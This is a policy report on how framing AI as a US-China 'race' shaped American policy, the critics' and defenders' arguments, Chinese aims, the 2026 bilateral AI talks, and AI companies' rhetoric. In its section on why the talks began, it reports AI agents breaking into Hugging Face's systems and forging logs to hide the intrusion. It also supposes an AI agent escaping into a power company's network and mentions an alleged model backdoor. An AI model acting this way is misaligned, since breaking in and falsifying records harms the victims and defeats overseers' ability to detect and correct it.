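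Officials may also be wrong about what voters want. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite with 13,687 members of the public and found that the elite thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. Their questions covered foreign policy in general. If elites also overestimate how badly voters want to win an AI race, they may talk tough to satisfy a demand that does not appear in the polls.

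An anonymous questionnaire would miss part of this, because the professionals Cerny and Truex surveyed could answer privately, while the pressure they described applies to what people say at work. An official might read the word "race" in an experiment without changing their mind, and still hesitate to argue for a joint safety agreement in a meeting where everyone else is using the word.

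## The race with China in American AI policy, 2017 to 2026

Washington began calling AI a race with China less than ten years ago. Transformer traces the habit to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Vladimir Putin said the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". This view was commonplace among governments by the time CNAS, a Washington think tank, published *Killer Apps* in 2019. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the AI contest could matter as much as the space race, or more.

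American companies soon began using the rivalry to seek public money and looser regulation. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Companies have continued to use the argument for both purposes.

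In 2019 Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, said in a debate that the United States was in danger of losing an "AI arms race". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, replied that machine learning is a set of methods with uses ranging from recognising images to composing music, and that it was far from clear what winning would mean. They also pointed to a neglected part of the interim report by the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress. The commission was warning about China, but it also recommended talks with China and Russia about AI in nuclear command and control.

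In its final report in 2021 the commission, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration also restricted sales of the chips to China. Earlier controls had targeted particular firms, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the new ones a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind frontier AI. Some of the commission's ideas reached the administration through former staff such as Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the controls.

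### Two finish lines

American officials who agree that there is a race disagree about where it ends. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior people in the Biden administration grew more worried that AGI might be close, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage from a January 2025 Axios report, based on private conversations with those officials, which said that every move was meant to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch". A few months earlier, a congressional commission on relations with China had recommended that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If the race ends at AGI, every advanced chip that reaches China helps it get there sooner, so the sensible policy is to withhold chips.

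David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, defined winning the race differently. He said it means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", where the stack includes everything from chips to finished models. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. The chipmaker Nvidia, which stood to gain most from sales, agreed and called the export controls "misguided". Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to the financial interests of American technology firms, which had got all the profit they could from controls on hardware and were looking for customers abroad.

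Suppose a Chinese company asks to buy 10,000 advanced chips. An official who wants the United States to reach AGI first would see a rival gaining computing power and refuse the sale. One who shares Sacks's goal would see a customer who will otherwise buy from Huawei and help it improve, and would approve the sale. Both could honestly claim to be trying to win the race, because the phrase doesn't specify what counts as winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly distinguishes a military victory, which calls for tight controls even on friendly countries that might leak chips, from an economic one, which it compares to securing oil.

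*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) has the words "Winning the Race" above its title. Its first sentence says the United States is in a race for "global dominance", and its second identifies the winner as "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem". This is Sacks's definition of winning, not the Biden officials'. Yet, as Arbel and Tokson point out, the plan also compares the contest to the space race, which had a single end point. The plan's opening sentence has become standard official language, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page now begins with a version of it.

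Chip policy has not followed Sacks consistently either. The administration had moved away from withholding chips, but it later restricted their use. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

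### The race as an argument against rules

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) recounts that industry witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 tied lightly regulated AI to American values, and that a number of senators then did the same. One speaker warned against copying China's state-driven regulation. But the Cambridge researcher Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleague Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that policymakers also hear that Beijing has little intention of regulating AI, and that American rules would therefore hand it the lead. Both claims support lighter American rules, though they are hard to reconcile.

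In 2024 the argument reached the public in California, where a bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged people to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The following March, when the White House was collecting suggestions for its Action Plan, OpenAI named China more than 30 times in its submission and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal. It wanted faster construction of data centres, more AI in government and looser copyright rules on training material. The argument is weakest for the copyright proposal. A Chinese company that trains on anything it likes does have an advantage over one that must pay for its material, but the same reasoning would count against almost any obligation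 that American firms have and Chinese firms lack.

Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The leader of a trade organisation called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that month, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden companies with European-style rules. Democrats use the frame too. Arbel and Tokson quote Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, warning that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind "everywhere".

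Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the most explicit trade of safety for speed when he ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems. He wrote that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not fully match those of its users.

### The critics' case

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made the basic objection to the language of a race in 2018, when it was new. They conceded that it reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But they worried that the rivalry could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that would encourage collaboration.

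By 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh had taken a harder line. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story of a race with China come almost entirely from the West and do not match how China describes its own AI development. He writes that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies, which use China as their reason not to slow down. He warns that a race with China could become real if Beijing reacts to the story.

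In 2026 he and three co-authors published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on how technology companies have used the story in Washington. One co-author is Transformer's editor and another wrote the Transformer article that draws on the paper, so the two are not independent sources. Both describe companies citing the rivalry with China when they ask for export controls, military contracts and less regulation. Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China while winning large contracts from it, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This doesn't prove that the companies were insincere, and the Transformer article allows that some believed what they were saying. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the think tank work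 that shaped the Biden administration's view of China. The story is therefore harder to attribute to industry lobbyists alone, because people mainly concerned about catastrophic risk also helped to spread it.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, asks whether deregulating for the sake of the race would achieve its own aim. He thinks this policy, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", makes sense only if the lead gained through speed lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and the lead makes the country safer than the missing rules would have. He disputes all three conditions. He reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and argues that clear rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. He also expects weak rules to spread dangerous abilities, such as help with designing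 biological weapons, to everyone, including adversaries.

Abiri's strongest argument is his case against a lasting lead, and more recent figures broadly support it. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best American models on public sale. The evidence about the cost of rules is thinner, since much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns pollution, and AI companies face nothing like the same rules. Abiri also describes the Regulation Sacrifice in a rather extreme form, in which any extra month of speed is worth more than any safeguard. A senator could reject that view and still think that fifty different state laws would be a costly way to regulate.

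Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, worry about how much danger officials will accept. They draw a comparison with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the analysis of technological risk. In the middle of the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both and use a supposed race with China to justify it. But Starr believed in the arms race and still wanted strict limits, so believing in a race does not commit anyone to lower standards.

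### The defenders' case

Many of those who want the United States to stay ahead share some of these worries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a large American lead and yet objects to the word. "Race", it warns, wrongly implies a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas the company expects a continuing contest. (It does not keep to this, and a few pages later describes the competition as largely "a race for compute", meaning computing power.)

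Anthropic's argument starts from what the Chinese Communist Party could do with frontier AI. Repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and AI could remove that limit. The Chinese military is already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. Had a Chinese company built such a model first, the Party would have had first use of it. These risks don't depend on the AI race having an end, since a government can do harm with a strong model whether or not a rival has a stronger one.

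It does depend on keeping a lead, and Anthropic's main claim about that lead concerns chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). If the government closed those routes, it says, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. This also responds to Abiri, since a gap that closed within months while the routes were open might close more slowly without them. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because a crackdown on distillation would also protect its products from cheaper imitations.

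In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he thinks a lead makes AI safer. If the United States and China are level, he argued, it is rational for both to keep going because the technology has so much economic and military value. If the United States is two years ahead, it can perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. He prefers to build that lead with export controls because speeding up leaves less time for care, while slowing a rival does not.

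The model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a close rival makes a leader less careful, gives some support to the first part. The arithmetic is less kind to the present situation. A company with a two-year lead that spends six months on safety keeps eighteen months, but one with a three-month lead ends up three months behind. (American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so their true lead is probably longer than three months.)

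Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down by law "absolutely correct". But his plan depends on such laws. A lead over China does not stop American companies from racing each other, and he said in the same interview that a law could, because it can bind them all. So he wants the controls first, to create the lead, and then regulation to use it. Opponents of regulation can quote his remark about China and leave out his case for regulation, and nobody has said how large the lead must be before regulation begins. Amodei has returned to the question in his essays on pacing AI development, and in November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

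Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) takes a similar idea further. He wanted to use part of the American lead to work on safety when AI begins to improve itself, and thought that Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The absence of a Chinese push in 2024 did not trouble him because he expected the Chinese government to recognise the importance of AGI eventually. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home, a danger that Aschenbrenner's own argument about totalitarian rule should have led him to consider. Aschenbrenner later started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, so he has a financial stake in the build-out he recommended, though this does not affect whether his argument is sound.

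### What China is aiming at

The critics say that China is not racing to build AGI. Its AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Its economic planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo described some interest in AGI in China but said that it was not driving Party policy or most investment.

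The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all announced that they are pursuing AGI. But their spending is much smaller than that goal would suggest. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

China's modest AI strategy is hard to interpret because a country short of chips would behave in much the same way whether or not it wanted AGI. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on AI safety in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. On that reading, the strategy partly reflects the American controls and could change if they loosened. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres. The best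 evidence against this reading is that the strategy is older than the shortage. AI+ copies the approach of Internet+, a plan from 2015, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment sees it as continuous with how the Party thought about AI six years ago, before the controls of 2022.

The critics are therefore probably right that the Chinese state has not been racing to AGI. This undercuts the congressional commission's case for a Manhattan Project and weakens the Biden officials' fear that China was about to get there first. It does much less damage to Anthropic's argument, which assumes only that the Chinese government wants strong AI for surveillance and war and has companies able to follow closely. The 2017 plan's goal of world leadership by 2030 is reason enough to think it does. China's present restraint also does not settle how Beijing would act if AGI seemed near. After Mythos Preview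 appeared, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst seemed concerned about the gap, complaining that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

Some writers accept that the United States and China are competing over AI but reject the idea of a race. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the rivalry and the risks are real, but questions whether the first country to AGI would gain a permanent advantage. Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one reaches superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States to the atomic bomb. If they are right, how quickly China can copy the leader matters more than whether it is trying to finish first.

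### Did the phrase change any decisions?

A slogan can be common in a policy debate without affecting decisions. One sign of this is that people use it to justify a decision already made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks later cited R1 as evidence that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal months before R1 came out.

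The Biden administration and the second Trump administration both talked about winning a race with China, but their chip policies differed. Biden's withheld chips, while Trump's first moved towards selling them and later tightened a control. Talk of a race therefore cannot explain the direction of policy. The change of people explains more of it. Sacks had invested in several AI companies, Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Nvidia had given a million dollars to Trump's inauguration. Talk of a race may still have influenced both policies by making AI urgent enough to get presidents' attention.

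Votes on AI regulation come closer to testing the race argument's influence. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the warnings about China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. The federal ban on state AI laws was the most prominent proposal in Congress to be defended with the race argument. The House passed it as one clause in an enormous budget bill, so its passage there is weak evidence of support for the ban itself. The Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1, a margin that exaggerates the opposition because even Cruz voted with the majority once the ban was clearly going to fail.

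Elections are weaker evidence of the race framing's influence. Leading the Future, a campaign group that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman set up in 2025, raised more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to AI and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority. After the November 2026 midterms, the publication Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, but that AI had not decided many votes.

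The best evidence that fear of China changed policy is what officials said off the record. Biden's advisers talked to Axios's reporters mainly about China, rather than about other subjects such as jobs or misinformation, which suggests that the rivalry was more than public rhetoric. A conversation with a reporter is not fully private, though, and the advisers may have wanted to sound tough even there. Their remarks are also evidence only for the influence of a belief about China and AGI, which they might have held just as firmly if nobody had ever called the competition a race. Critics make the larger claim that the word "race" itself does harm. Supporting that claim requires evidence that separates the effect of the word from the effect of the belief, and the record in Washington contains almost no such evidence.

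Researchers could look for evidence that the race framing influences legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* describes senators taking up the industry's argument after witnesses had set it out, but some senators may already have held that view. Comparing each senator's speeches and votes before and after the hearings would help show whether they had. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describes it as an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. Researchers could test this by sending legislators' offices two versions of the same briefing, one that mentions the race with China and one that doesn't, and comparing how many meetings each gets. Counting which bills pass would not be a good test, because sponsors may add the word to bills that were already popular.

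Hegseth's order ties the race framing to policy most directly, because it gives the race as the reason to accept imperfect alignment. Even so, a defence secretary who wanted speed for other reasons could have used the same justification. The framing may have had a clearer effect abroad. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, and she heard a Chinese participant complain that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

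## American and Chinese talks on AI in 2026

Samm Sacks heard the Chinese complaint about the Action Plan's first line in July 2025. In May 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to start official talks on AI, and by late November their presidents had discussed AI at three summits. American leaders described AI as a race throughout, so the year is a rough test of the claim that such language blocks cooperation.

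### Three summits

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks but found it far more laissez-faire and not much interested.

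Attitudes changed after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, its vulnerability-finding model. According to the same newspaper story, alarm about Mythos in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. During the visit, the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in the newsletter aisafetychina, noted that China's announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and could begin within four to eight weeks.

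The talks took about four months. Over the summer, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI firms. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

On Sunday 13 September Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, the remark quoted at the start of this report, and dismissed people who warn about the technology as "very negative forces". A week later Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

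Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Kratsios said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

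The presidents met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres took effect. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi urged the two countries to guard together against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump proposed closer cooperation on AI, farm products and energy.

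Bessent was more definite the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further by reporting agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Xinhua nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions them, so that claim needs better support.

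According to the September fact sheet, both leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese side does not seem to have taken this up. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and only Trump of "super intelligence". If the name did catch on, it could do some harm. Researchers use "superintelligence" in a much stronger sense, and a government that took the word literally might overestimate the benefit of being first.

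### What each side gave up

The two governments agreed on a way to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither agreed to train fewer models, release them later or spend less on them. Giving a warning carries some risk, because the government reveals to a rival that a company has lost control of a system and may suggest how it happened. Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

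China arguably conceded more than the United States. Its officials object to American chip controls, yet they accepted talks that excluded those controls, and Washington tightened them days before the Shenzhen meeting. China also signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that discourages rules written specifically for AI, although Beijing presents itself as a champion of global AI governance. In the Reuters report *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Laurie Chen (2026) called this a rare show of alignment. The main American concession was holding official talks after more than a year without them.

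None of this appears to be binding. The governments have published no treaty text or provisions for inspections or penalties. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The military understanding is just as loose. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. An officer who spends a few seconds approving a machine's list of targets might count as "involved", and each side can decide for itself which operations are "major". In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested making the Lima statement more detailed and operational, with frameworks for assessing and controlling the risks.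 Bessent's version extends the principle from nuclear weapons to all major military action but does not add this detail.

The alert channel could still work without enforcement, at least for some accidents. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that a government might mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack, with little time to find out which it was. A government whose system has failed therefore has a selfish reason to report it. Suppose, for illustration, that a government loses 2 points if it reports an accident and 20 if another government retaliates for a supposed attack. If a report reliably prevents the mistake, reporting is the better choice whenever the chance of retaliation without one is above one in ten.

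An American AI agent that escapes into a Chinese power company's network would easily pass that test, but a dangerous failure inside a Californian laboratory that nobody outside has noticed would not. The channel is therefore likely to carry news of accidents the other side would have detected anyway, and much less likely to carry early warnings that would help developers in both countries avoid the same mistake.

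### How China reads the phrase

Xiao has made the fullest Chinese case against describing AI development as a race. Her centre's argument, covered in the first section of this report, is that such language puts speed first and feeds mistrust. In *Beyond the AI Race*, published around the time of the Beijing summit, she adds that it makes joint measures politically difficult, because whoever proposes one appears to be giving up an advantage. Many of the Washington professionals whom Cerny and Truex interviewed described a similar pressure.

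She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and recommended smaller steps, such as exchanging evaluation methods, holding joint accident drills and setting up a channel for incidents. The governments have since agreed to the channel and say they will exchange testing methods. The events of 2026 fit her view that race talk limits cooperation to small steps better than they fit the claim that it prevents cooperation altogether.

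The prediction in her September article held up less well. She wrote that progress would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue and toned down the talk of rivalry. Washington did neither in November, and the Shenzhen meeting still went ahead, though it may have achieved less as a result. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not saying publicly what it wanted from the talks, which let the United States shape much of the agenda. Because she is willing to criticise her own government, she is a more credible source than the state press.

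*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) appeared in the state-run Chinese newspaper *Global Times* the day after Trump's remark about winning. The article quoted Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, who said that American fear that China would catch up was pushing safety aside, and that a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to build. It also included the Chinese Foreign Ministry's response to Dario Amodei, who had proposed that democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. A spokesman called such rhetoric "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

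*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), a calmer essay in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, argues that if each side assumes the other will exploit any restraint, speeding up looks rational to both. American critics of the race metaphor describe the same security dilemma. Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real and doesn't expect it to soften, but sees regular dialogue as a way to stop it from reinforcing itself.

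Both publications serve a government with an interest in this argument. If there is no race, Washington has less reason to withhold chips, and Xin's statement that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages" can be used to argue against export controls as well as for safety. Chinese state media also describe AI as a contest when China is doing well. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compared how officials, state media and internet users in both countries talked about DeepSeek, and found that Xinhua had presented the company's R1 model as coming from nowhere to put China in the lead, and as proof that the chip controls had failed.

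This interest makes complaints in the state press poor evidence that the phrase hurts people in China who want safety rules. The argument may still be right, since American critics without that interest make it too.

The remark Sacks heard in Shanghai is better evidence, because the speaker was describing a difficulty in China's own debate. An advocate of guardrails there would have to answer colleagues who point to an American plan for "global dominance", much as advocates in Washington have to answer those who point to Beijing. But it is a single remark, known only through Sacks, and later events do not suggest that the advocates lost the argument. In July 2026 Xi devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety. Around the end of August China's internet regulator warned publicly of "extreme" risks of losing control of AI. The advocates might have got this far sooner if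 the American plan had opened differently, but outsiders cannot tell.

Officials can also use the race metaphor to encourage cooperation. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety, in which each side would "check brakes before setting off".

### Why the talks began

Framing AI as a race was common in Washington in 2024, when the two countries held official talks on AI, in 2025, when they held none, and in 2026, when the talks resumed. So the framing can't by itself explain why the talks stopped or why they resumed. It may have made cooperation slower or narrower. The clearest sign of this in the 2026 record is that Trump said he was reluctant about guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But this shows the influence of wanting a lead, which he might have wanted just as much without the word "race".

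The phrase may also have helped by making AI important enough for presidents to discuss. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that the September deal acknowledged China as serious competition. Governments have little need for an emergency line to a country that cannot hurt them. But the response to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 counts against this explanation. Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling the model AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Race talk had rarely been louder, and it led that summer to a plan for winning and no official talks.

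Fifteen months later Mythos alarmed both governments, and discussions of a channel followed within weeks. R1 had mainly been a sign that China was catching up, whereas Mythos was a sign that a model could seriously damage either country, whoever built it. Further incidents showed the same risk. Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July and forged logs to hide it. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, and that the Chinese worried that the United States regulated its most advanced models too little.

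This is the best-supported explanation, but the diplomatic calendar probably mattered as well. Trump and Xi had planned unusually many meetings for one year, and leaders need results to announce at summits. Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major part of the September summit, according to Reuters. Bessent had expected the talks by mid-July, but they took place four days before that summit, and the Hugging Face attack did not lead the governments to hold them sooner. A dialogue on AI was also easier to offer than a concession on chips or Taiwan. The governments may have chosen this subject because of the incidents, and reached an agreement when they did because of the summits.

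### Safer without being slower

Nothing the two governments agreed this year requires either of them to slow AI development. Some analysts think agreements of this kind are the right aim for now. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) starts from the premise that neither country is ready to slow down but that they still have plenty to discuss. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Zhang and Du, 2026) makes a longer case. It describes the pace of development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government fears that slowing would hand the other the lead. But it argues that both would lose if an AI-driven cyberattack spread through software that both countries use, and that containing one would not require trust, a slower pace or sharing frontier models.

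In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, who has taken part in the unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have led for seven years, said it rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Bessent argued similarly after Shenzhen, saying that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must keep their lead.

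In the RAND model of the race, this position has a serious problem. In the earlier stag hunt example, the advantage of racing alone was 6 points and the shared harm was 10. If hotlines and shared testing methods cut the harm to 5, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did. Making the race less dangerous would thus turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma and remove each country's reason to hold back when the other does.

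If both countries were going to race anyway, though, the same measures halve the harm, from 10 points to 5. So the case for such talks depends partly on whether a mutual slowdown was ever possible. In 2026 it does not seem to have been, since Trump wanted to preserve the US lead and Beijing has shown no sign of offering to stop trying to catch up. Talks could also make a slowdown easier to negotiate later. Xiao hopes that small joint projects will gradually build enough trust to manage shared risks, and any future limit on development would need people on both sides who already know how the other side tests its models. That benefit depends on officials continuing to meet, and the Geneva channel did not continue after the US presidency changed hands.

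## How AI companies describe competition to their staff and to each other

The agreements of 2026 left the pace of AI development to the companies that build it. Those companies have described their rivalry in public documents since 2018. Some of these documents commit a company to hold back, or release it from holding back, depending on what another company does.

### Promises about winning

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. As a typical trigger, it suggested the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

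In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this promise amounts to an enmity of 0 towards a careful rival, the level that makes every team most cautious. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, has always presented itself as the careful company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as the one now winning, and OpenAI has kept competing with it.

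In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and, Reuters reported at the time, approached Anthropic about a merger within days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined. Altman returned after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The board was not invoking OpenAI's Charter, but a board that did would need the same employees, many of whom own a stake in the company, to start helping a competitor succeed.

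OpenAI's Charter presented competition as a danger, but the company's later documents present it partly as a safeguard. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) worries about power ending up in few hands. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Both views of competition can be right, since ordinary commercial rivalry spreads power, while a race in the last stage of AGI development may not leave time for safety precautions. Which view applies depends on how close the companies think they are to AGI.

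Anthropic's founders wanted companies to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He explains how it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

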